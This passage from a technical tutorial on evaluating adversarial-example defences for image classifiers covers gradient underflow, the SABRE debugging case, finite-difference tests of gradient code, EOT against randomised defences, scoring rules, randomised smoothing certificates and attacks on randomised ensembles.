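| 16.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 75% too large | about right |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | about right |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | about right |
| 95 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² | 0 | subnormal, or 0 if flushed |
| 105 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0 | 0 |

When the logit gap is between 17 and 87, the gradient is incomplete but not zero, so counting zeros won't detect the problem. The gradient still includes the term for raising the other class's logit, but not the term for lowering the true one. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the other logit at a rate of 1. The attacker should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the gap. But with the true-class term missing, the computed gradient has the wrong sign, and PGD brightens the pixel.

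The gradient can also disappear before the gap reaches 87. Many training libraries average the loss over a batch, which divides every image's gradient by the batch size. With 1,000 images, this lowers the limit by $\ln 1000$, or about 7. Summing the loss instead avoids this. Small weights in the network can shrink the gradient further.

### Zero gradients in undefended ballot classifiers

*Busting the Paper Ballot* found this problem in models without any defence. The models use 40 × 50 pixel images to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The researchers trained six kinds of model, from a linear support vector machine to large vision transformers, on two greyscale datasets. The easy dataset contains 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the harder one adds 423,703 artificial borderline marks.

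One experiment ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and recorded when every entry of the gradient was zero. For a ResNet-20 trained on the easy dataset, this happened at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network trained on the harder dataset, it happened on 498 of the filled bubbles and none of the blank ones. It never happened with the support vector machine. Where every image had a zero gradient, the average probabilities were 1 and 0 to the precision reported.

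To find the cause, the researchers compared two similar borderline marks and worked through the last layer by hand. The first had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 and a zero gradient, while the second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 and a nonzero gradient. They attribute the zero gradient to underflow, but the gap between the first pair of logits is 97.8, which falls between the two limits. The smaller probability is about $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent as a subnormal number, so underflow explains the result only if subnormals were flushed to zero. In the second case the gap is 36.6, so the gradient's true-class entry should also have been zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Losing this entry may not have mattered much, since the two logits are nearly mirror images and lowering one probably raises the other.

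The researchers also suspect TensorFloat-32, a number format that the machine-learning library PyTorch uses for convolutions on some graphics processors. It has fewer significant digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers but the same range, so it can change the logits but doesn't raise the threshold for underflow. The researchers acknowledge that zero gradients also occur in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

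They repaired the attack by changing its loss. AutoAttack's difference-of-logits ratio divides the gap between the true logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the first- and third-largest logits. With only two classes there is no third logit, so they kept just the numerator:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y.$$

The margin loss has a derivative of $-1$ with respect to the true logit and $+1$ with respect to the strongest rival logit, however confident the network is. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD, first with cross-entropy and then with this margin loss.

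| Model and training data | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, easy | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.5% | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder | 16.8% / 0% | 30.4% / 0% | 64.7% / 0% | 64.5% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% |
| Small convolutional network, harder | 100% / 100% | 82.5% / 82.4% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 49.8% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% |
| VGG-16, harder | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 49.2% / 49.5% | 0% / 0% | 45.3% / 0% |
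| CaiT transformer, harder | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 9.0% / 9.2% | 0% / 0% |

When the attack used cross-entropy, the second ResNet-20 seemed to become more robust as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, and it kept 64.4% accuracy when the attacker could replace the whole image. Its accuracy was 0% at every budget when the attack used the margin loss.

Nearly all of the small convolutional network's filled bubbles had zero gradients, but the repaired attack did no better than the original at budgets up to 16/255. The masking changed the network's score only at larger budgets. At 16/255, the repaired attack fooled the network on every blank bubble and on no filled one. A zero gradient therefore shows that the attack couldn't search around an image, but it doesn't show that an adversarial example existed within the budget.

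### Other repairs for saturated losses

The margin loss ignores every class except the true one and its strongest rival. Another solution keeps them all but divides the logits by their own gap before computing cross-entropy, as Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, explain:

$$L_{\text{rescaled}} = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}.$$

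Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits. After rescaling, the gap between them is always $t$, so the softmax can't saturate. An earlier version fixed $t$ at 1. Yu and colleagues instead recompute $t$ before each step to make the important part of the gradient as large as possible. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, this means maximising $t(1-p_y)$, and with two classes the best $t$ is always about 1.28.

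The attacker has to treat $\Delta$ as a constant when differentiating, which is called detaching it. Otherwise, in a two-class problem, the gradient would be zero, because the rescaled gap would be $t$ for every image and the loss would never change while $t$ stayed fixed.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD. The clearest case was a defence based on neural level sets, which had 81.30% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with the difference-of-logits ratio, 40.07% with a margin loss and 40.12% with the rescaled loss. AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps, reduced accuracy to 39.77%. For the other fourteen CIFAR-10 networks tested with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with the rescaled loss than with cross-entropy.

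They take the improvement as evidence that floating-point error is a core weakness of cross-entropy. That is plausible for the neural level sets, but the evidence is weaker for the other networks. Rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each class, which could strengthen it even in exact arithmetic. The comparison doesn't include a run of cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic, which would separate the two explanations. Their error bound treats rounding error as a fixed amount. This suits the true-class entry, where the computer subtracts two numbers close to 1, but not small numbers computed directly, which keep their relative precision until they approach underflow.

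No single loss was the strongest on every model. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, accuracy was 48.66% under the margin loss, 47.69% under cross-entropy and 47.05% under the rescaled loss, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. On one MNIST network, the rescaled loss was very slightly weaker than cross-entropy. An evaluator should therefore run at least cross-entropy and a margin loss.

Saturation can also stop attacks that use no gradient. Attacks on text classifiers often replace words one at a time and watch whether the probability of the true class falls. If that probability stays at almost exactly 1, the attacker can't tell which replacements help. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this by dividing a film-review classifier's logits by a temperature $T$ far below 1:

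$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A lower temperature makes the model more confident without changing its predicted labels, so it can't change the model's true robustness. Yet accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. The attacker can undo the effect by choosing a temperature at which the model's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data, then finding adversarial examples on the rescaled model and testing them on the original. This lowered accuracy to 20.45%.

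Training can produce the same overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues traced it to a step that normalises gradients in a form of adversarial training called DDi-AT. The resulting model kept 61.07% accuracy under the same attack, but only 23.08% once the attacker corrected the temperature. Almost all of its apparent advantage over the ordinary model was therefore due to overconfidence.

### Debugging SABRE

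SABRE is a defence that filters the frequencies in an image and reconstructs the image before classification. Diallo and Patras presented it in *Sabre* (2024) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Nicholas Carlini broke three successive versions of its code by changing one line each time, and described the attacks in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

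The published results already showed that the attack had failed. In an accompanying post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Carlini points out that the paper claimed over 60% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This is impossible, because the grey-square attack described earlier limits accuracy at that budget to about 10%.

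In another result, the defence scored about 83% on clean images and 94% under attack. According to Carlini's post, Diallo and Patras replied that the defence had removed noise from the images, which made them easier to classify. Carlini answered that an attacker can leave the image unchanged. Doing so would have reduced accuracy to 83%, making it a stronger attack than the one in the paper.

In the first version, the apparent robustness came from a BPDA wrapper that was meant to help the attack. The evaluation had wrapped the whole filtering stage, which was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a useful derivative with a worse one. The wrapper presumably used the identity, since the code specifies no other substitute, and the identity doesn't reflect which frequencies the filter removes. Removing the wrapper reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

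Diallo and Patras said their first code release was incomplete and published a second version, which included a rounding step that the paper had not described. They said they had left such details out because space was limited and the details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence needs the new component, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the first attack still breaks the defence.

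The second version's code names the rounding step "diff_round", presumably for "differentiable rounding", but its derivative was of little use to the attack. A rounding function can have a nonzero slope almost everywhere and still mislead an attacker, as this example shows:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{round}(x) - 0.1\,\big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big).$$

This function jumps up by 1.1 at each halfway point, so it rises overall, but between the jumps its slope is $-0.1$. An attacker who follows the local slope moves every pixel in the wrong direction. Carlini repaired the attack on SABRE by wrapping the rounding in BPDA, and accuracy fell below the baseline.

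Diallo and Patras replied that the defence needed a further change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini reports emailing them six times over six weeks without receiving the code, and published the critique on 6 May 2024. Diallo and Patras supplied a third version later that month, with about 300 lines of changes. Carlini commented out one line while computing the attack, and accuracy was 0% again.

The rounding may still make MNIST digits harder to attack. In the second version, a formula sets the number of decimal places from the attack budget. At 8/255 it keeps one decimal place, which gives eleven brightness levels. At 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, it keeps none, so every pixel becomes black or white. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are already close to black or white, and an attacker limited to 0.3 can flip only those that start between 0.2 and 0.8. Any robustness gained this way may be real,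 but it comes from thresholding nearly black-and-white pictures and would not carry over to photographs.

### Testing the gradient code

Gradient code needs unit tests. The faults in SABRE were in short pieces of code. Unit tests would also help with code that differentiates through diffusion purifiers, where gradient bugs have occurred too, and with Stochastic Activation Pruning, a randomised defence that is also numerically unstable.

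**Compare the gradient with finite differences.** Choose a direction $v$, measure how fast the loss changes along it, and compare the result with the slope that the returned gradient $g$ predicts:

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx \sum_i v_i\, g_i.$$

The sign of the gradient is a good direction for a finite-difference check, because PGD will step along it. A few random directions help catch gradient entries that the code has wrongly set to zero. If the defence is random, both loss evaluations and the gradient need the same random seed.

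The evaluator should use the margin loss for this test, because a saturated cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The measured slope is then also zero, so a useless gradient passes the test.

A very small step $h$ tests whether the code computes the local derivative correctly. The backward-sloping function above passes this test because its local slope is negative, but a step as large as the attack's own crosses some of the jumps and shows that the loss changes in the opposite direction. Both sizes are worth trying, since a derivative can be correct and still not help an attacker.

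Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic can show whether rounding error is affecting the attack. It is slower, but a hundred images are enough to find most problems. The true-class entry of the cross-entropy gradient stays nonzero up to a logit gap of about 37, compared with 17 in 32-bit, and the other entries stay nonzero up to at least 708. If zeros disappear, underflow caused them. If accuracy under the same attack falls, rounding error was probably weakening the attack. But the true-class entry is still zero at a gap of 50, so 64-bit arithmetic can't replace a loss that doesn't saturate.

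Higher precision also makes the finite-difference test more reliable. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart. If the loss is in that range and $h = 0.00001$, rounding alone can change the measured slope by about 0.05.

Automatic differentiation treats a detached value as a constant even if it depends on the image. Common causes are explicit detach commands, code that runs with gradient tracking switched off, and conversion to another library's arrays and back. If every path from the image to the loss has such a break, there is no gradient at all. A partial break is harder to notice because the attack runs without any error message. For example, if a defence computes $x + r(x)$ and the code detaches $r(x)$, the derivative comes out as 1 instead of $1 + r'(x)$. The evaluator can find these breaks by working backwards from the loss, checking at each stage that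 a gradient arrives and that it matches finite differences for that stage alone.

| Fault | Finite difference with a tiny step | Finite difference with an attack-sized step | Repeat in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underflow in cross-entropy | Margin loss has a slope, cross-entropy gradient is zero | Same | Zeros disappear, up to a gap of at least 708 |
| Wrong stand-in for a differentiable stage | Disagrees | Usually disagrees | No change |
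| Rounding that slopes backwards | Agrees | Opposite sign | No change |
| Hard rounding | Both usually zero | Loss changes although the gradient is zero | No change |
| Partly detached value | Disagrees | Usually disagrees | No change |

A deliberate approximation will fail some of these tests. For example, BPDA's gradient should differ from the derivative of a rounding operation measured with a tiny step, and the rescaled loss treats its gap as a constant during differentiation by design. The evaluator should test everything else first, then check whether a full-sized step along the approximate gradient raises the loss.

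The evaluator first attacks the classifier alone, which should have close to 0% accuracy under attack if it had no adversarial training. The evaluator then adds the defence's components back one at a time, repeating the attack after each to see which ones raise accuracy. A component that raises accuracy may make the model more robust, or it may break the gradient. To find out which, the evaluator computes adversarial examples with that component removed or approximated, then tests them on the complete defence. If these examples succeed more often than those computed through the component, its gradient was weakening the attack.

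## Randomness at test time

Some defences make random changes each time they classify an image, for example by adding noise, resizing the image or switching off part of the network. Because these changes will be different when the defence classifies the finished adversarial image, an evaluator has to attack the defence's average behaviour. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success, because the same image can receive different labels.

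### From one draw to the average

Suppose a defence picks one of two transformations with equal probability. Brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 1 under one transformation and lowers it at a rate of 3 under the other. On average, brightening the pixel lowers the loss at a rate of 1, so the attacker should darken it. PGD with one draw per step brightens the pixel half the time and darkens it half the time, so its value fluctuates randomly around the starting value however long the attack runs.

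EOT averages the gradients before taking the sign. Write $\theta$ for the random numbers, $p(\theta)$ for their distribution and $L(x,\theta)$ for the loss they produce. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(x,\theta)\right] = \nabla_x \int L(x,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \nabla_x L(x,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(x,\theta_i).$$

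Moving the gradient inside the integral requires that $p(\theta)$ does not depend on the image. For almost every draw of $\theta$, the loss must also change without jumps as the image changes, and its slopes must stay within a bound whose average over draws is finite.

Averaging gradients over random draws fails for random rounding because rounding has jumps. Suppose a defence adds a uniform random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to $7x$, rounds to one of eight levels, and divides by 7. Its average output is $x$, which has a slope of 1. But the derivative in each draw is zero almost everywhere, so averaging it over a million draws still gives zero. The attacker has to use BPDA within each draw and then average the resulting gradients.

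Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, point out that with cross-entropy, averaging the loss over several runs gives a different result from computing the loss on the averaged output. If the deployed system averages its class probabilities over several runs, the attacker should do the same before computing the loss. Khan and colleagues similarly found that when the noise is in the output probabilities, averaging the noisy losses leaves an error that more samples don't remove, because the loss takes a logarithm.

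### When the random choice depends on the input

Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. The probabilities depend on the sizes of the activations, and so on the image. If $p(\theta \mid x)$ depends on $x$, the product rule adds a term:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\left[L\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x L(x,\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(x,\theta)\,\nabla_x \log p(\theta \mid x)\right].$$

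Ordinary EOT computes only the first term. In an extreme case, the missing term is the whole gradient. Suppose a single unit has an activation $a$ between 0 and 1, survives with probability $a$, and is divided by $a$ if it survives. Its output is 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. Once a draw fixes whether the unit survives, changing $a$ slightly doesn't change the output, so every sampled gradient is zero. The average loss still changes, at a rate of $L(1) - L(0)$, because $a$ controls how often the output is 1.

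SAP is less extreme, and Athalye and colleagues broke it without the extra term. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradient explode when the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$.

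If the extra term matters, an attacker can estimate it by multiplying each draw's loss by $\nabla_x \log p(\theta \mid x)$ and averaging. This estimate is usually noisy, but first subtracting a constant from the loss, such as its recent average, can reduce the noise without changing the expected value.

### How many draws an attack needs

Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance of the gradient by $n$. If one entry has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the noise is Gaussian, the probability that the averaged entry has the correct sign is

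$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the sign is right 54% of the time with one draw, 62% with 10 and 84% with 100. Being right 95% of the time takes about 270 draws.

An attack can still succeed when each step has a 54% chance of moving a pixel in the right direction, because later steps correct some of the errors of earlier ones. With one draw per step, the pixel takes a random walk that tends slightly in the right direction, and the projection stops it at the edge of the budget. Once the walk settles, the pixel is typically about six steps from the correct edge. With a budget of 8/255, six steps of 2/255 cover 12/255, which is more than the distance from the original value to the edge, while six steps of 0.2/255 cover only 1.2/255. The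 table shows the pixel's average position if the mean and noise of its gradient stay the same throughout.

| Step size | Draws per step | Average position, as a share of the way to the correct edge | Gradients needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1 | 26% | A few dozen |
| 2/255 | 100 | 94% | About 600 |
| 0.2/255 | 1 | 86% | About 500 |

Many small steps can therefore do almost as well as many draws per step, with a similar amount of computation. More steps of 2/255 wouldn't help, because the pixel has already settled. Small steps that use only the gradient's sign can't always replace multiple draws, because they follow the more common sign, which can differ from the sign of the average, as in the example with the two transformations.

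In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks with a single random draw per step.

| Defence | Published attack: steps × draws | Success | One draw per step: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
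| Detector that tests images with added noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attack on random crops also reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. The SAP result suggests that iterating and fixing the numerical fault mattered more than averaging.

Averaging gradients over several random draws helps an attack more when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures and tried to force a chosen wrong label, using 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each step, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each. An evaluator should therefore try both ways of dividing the same number of gradients.

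The number of draws is large enough when adding more no longer lowers accuracy. *DRIFT* (2025) reports such a test of its own random defence, with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 5.82 points at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.34 points. The attack was still getting stronger at 20 draws, so the score there probably overstates the defence's robustness.

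EOT doesn't smooth a jagged loss, so the attacker also needs to average gradients over nearby inputs against some random defences. When Eustratiadis and colleagues used this averaging to attack a network that adds correlated random noise to its internal features, the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 58.6% to 37.6%.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of draws

Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding at the same 2018 conference as SAP. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

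Their strongest attack optimised an image against a small, fixed set of these combinations of size and position. It reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues say the attack overfitted to that set. An image of this size has 268,203 colour values, so the attack had ample freedom to find changes that worked for the chosen sizes and positions but not for others.

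Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". EOT makes it practical by sampling new combinations at every step, so the attacker doesn't have to try them all and the image cannot overfit to a fixed few. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$, and made the defended model output their chosen label every time. They counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten runs.

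### Attacks that stop too early

An attack on an ordinary model can stop at the first misclassified image it finds, but with a random defence that image may be so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw gives the correct label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* by computing adversarial examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, then adding random noise of up to 8/255 before classifying them.

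| Attack | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% |
| Square Attack | 0.39% | 56.41% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% |

FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds. PGD keeps raising the loss and moves further past the decision boundary. An evaluator who ran only FAB would wrongly conclude that the noise had made the network robust.

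Two of AutoAttack's four attacks have this weakness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that AutoAttack with ten draws per gradient was weaker than a plain EOT attack, and recommends maximising the expected loss instead of looking for a point that the model misclassifies once.

The attacker must also choose the final image carefully. If the defence misclassifies an image in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one error in 100 checks is 63%. An attack that saves the first image to cause an error may therefore keep one that the defence classifies correctly 99% of the time. The evaluator should score the saved image on new random draws.

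### Three ways to score a random defence

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the defence classifies attacked image $i$ correctly in one run. Three common scores average different functions of $p_i$ over the test set.

| Score | What it averages | Deployment it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run | $p_i$ | The system runs the model once, and the attacker gets one attempt |
| Worst-of-$N$ | $p_i^N$ | The attacker can submit the same image $N$ times and needs one success |
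| Majority-vote | The probability that the correct label is the most common in $N$ runs | The system runs the model $N$ times for each decision |

A defence's single-run accuracy doesn't determine its worst-of-10 or majority-vote accuracy. Suppose the defence has a 10% chance of misclassifying each attacked image on each independent run, so its single-run accuracy is 90%. Ten runs on an image include at least one error 65% of the time, so worst-of-10 accuracy is only 35%. They include six or more errors about 0.015% of the time, so majority-vote accuracy is close to 100%. If the defence instead always misclassifies the same 10% of images and never the others, all three scores are 90%.

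Voting can also help the attacker. In a two-class problem, if an adversarial example fools the defence in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 101 runs will give the wrong label about 98% of the time.

Worst-of-$N$ suits settings such as spam or malware filters, where failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who resubmits the same image. It compares a random defence with a version that reuses the same random numbers every time. The two have the same expected accuracy in a single run, but only the random version gets worse with repeated attempts. The paper states that $p_i^N$ can never exceed the fixed version's accuracy. This holds on average but not for every image, because a fixed draw that gives the wrong label will always give it.

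In one experiment, 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image were classified and the results grouped into votes. Random voting did worse than fixed voting under repeated attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. A system that votes and allows retries therefore needs a worst-of-$N$ score computed on the votes.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that evaluators should score only the average output, and should use enough draws to estimate it accurately before calling an attack successful. That is fair if the deployed system also averages over many runs. If it runs the model only once, a chance error on that run still counts, and scoring the average would overstate the system's robustness.

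The denominator of the robustness score can matter as much as the number of runs. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives an example with two classes, centred at −1 and +1 on a line, and an attacker who can move any point by 1. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The appendix measures robustness only among points that the model classified correctly before the attack. The last column uses all points as the denominator instead.

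| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct points that survive the attack | Correct after the attack, out of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Noise, adjusted, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

In this example the defence protects no points. It seems to help only because the noise lowers clean accuracy, which removes fragile points from the denominator. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A defence that chains several random transformations protected a network that had not been trained on transformed images, but became nearly useless once the network had learned to classify them accurately.

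### If the attacker knew the draw

An evaluator can remove the randomness by fixing the seed, so that the attack and the final classification use the same random numbers. Yuezhang and Wei did this for diffusion purifiers and found that the purifiers' robustness fell sharply. They describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimises an image against the average defence and then tests it on one draw. EOT's attack direction had an average correlation of only 0.17 with that of an attacker who knew the draw.

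They attribute the difference in robustness to gradient masking. But some of it may be real protection, since under the usual threat model the attacker must choose the image before the defence draws its numbers. If $A(\delta,\theta)$ is 1 when the defence is correct under perturbation $\delta$ and draw $\theta$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\min_\delta A(\delta,\theta)\right] \;\le\; \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[A(\delta,\theta)\right].$$

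The left side is accuracy against a perfect attacker who knows each draw, and the right side is single-run accuracy against a perfect attacker who doesn't. An EOT attack gives an upper bound on the right side. A fixed-seed attack estimates the left side, though it may also miss adversarial examples. If the two scores are close, keeping the draw secret adds little robustness. If they are far apart, either the EOT attack is too weak or no single perturbation works for most draws, and the evaluator needs a stronger EOT attack to tell which.

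Lucas and colleagues found that keeping the noise secret added almost nothing to the robustness of a defence that votes over noisy copies of an image. Under PGD, the versions with random and fixed noise were about equally robust once each used around five copies. This suggests that the robustness came from averaging over nearby inputs.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves more generally that a majority vote over enough random draws, chosen in advance, is almost as robust as the original random classifier. The required number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of choices the attacker has. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that logarithm is about 8,700, so the guarantee may need far more draws than the five or so that were enough in the experiment.

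### A certificate from Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing shows that randomness can support a real guarantee. It turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier that returns the label $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that $F$ gives the same label everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

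$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This simpler version requires $p_A > 0.5$, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states. The base classifier may itself be random, as *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) states in its version of the theorem.

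The proof asks how much a perturbation $\delta$ can reduce $p_A$. The perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|_2$. The worst possible base classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and gives label A to everything on one side. Shifting the cloud towards the other side reduces the probability of A to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

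No other classifier with the same $p_A$ can lose more, so A keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The guarantee depends only on these probabilities, so it applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

The certified distances are often small. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so this certificate covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about 1.5/255. Covering 8/255 with $\sigma = 1$ would require a $p_A$ of about 0.96, under noise strong enough to hide most of the picture.

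The certificate also applies only to the majority label across noisy runs. In the same example, a perturbation of length 0.32 could lower the chance of a correct label in a single run from 90% to 50%.

A real system has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to $1.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about $3.8\sigma$.

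Attacking the smoothed classifier gives an upper bound on its robustness, which can be compared with the certificate. The classifier counts votes, which have no useful derivative, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also defines a soft version that averages class scores instead. An attacker can use EOT on the soft version and then test the resulting adversarial examples on the voting classifier.

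Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. A common remedy, described in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) argues theoretically that, beyond linear classifiers, enough smoothing to remove small pockets of adversarial examples also introduces many errors.

### Randomised ensembles

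A defender can also pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. If every classifier can be fooled but no single perturbation fools two of them, an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the classifier is picked can fool only one. With two equally likely classifiers, accuracy under attack is 50%, compared with 0% for either one alone.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues used game theory to argue that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their randomised ensemble kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves a condition under which randomising helps in a related problem, where people change their own data to get a favourable decision.

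*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack on such ensembles had been too weak. An ensemble has only a few members, so Pinot and colleagues could compute the expected loss exactly, with no sampling noise. But the attack was still weak because raising the expected loss doesn't always lower the expected accuracy.

Maximising the expected loss against a randomised defence can lead to a move that fools none of its classifiers, even when another allowed move would fool one. Suppose the defence picks between two classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker can move a two-dimensional input a distance of up to 1 in any direction. One classifier makes a mistake if the input moves more than 0.9 to the right, and the other if it moves more than 0.9 upwards. At the starting point, the gradient of the expected loss is diagonal, but a diagonal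 move of length 1 goes only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier. Moving the full distance to the right fools one. If each classifier's margin is its signed distance from the error threshold, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 for the diagonal move and 0.54 for the move to the right, so a perfect optimiser of the expected loss would choose the diagonal move.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) that directly targets the ensemble's expected accuracy. It goes through the classifiers in order of how often the ensemble uses them. For each one, it approximates the nearest decision boundary as flat and adjusts the perturbation to cross it, keeping the change only if the expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that if the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the input correctly, ARC finds an adversarial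 example whenever one exists within the perturbation budget, and that PGD on the expected loss can miss it.

They then trained a ResNet-20 ensemble by the method of Pinot and colleagues. At $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.10% under PGD on the expected loss but only 40.71% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network scored 45.66% under PGD, so adding the second classifier probably made the defence weaker. Random restarts of PGD didn't expose this weakness, since accuracy was 62.95% with ten restarts and 62.80% with one.

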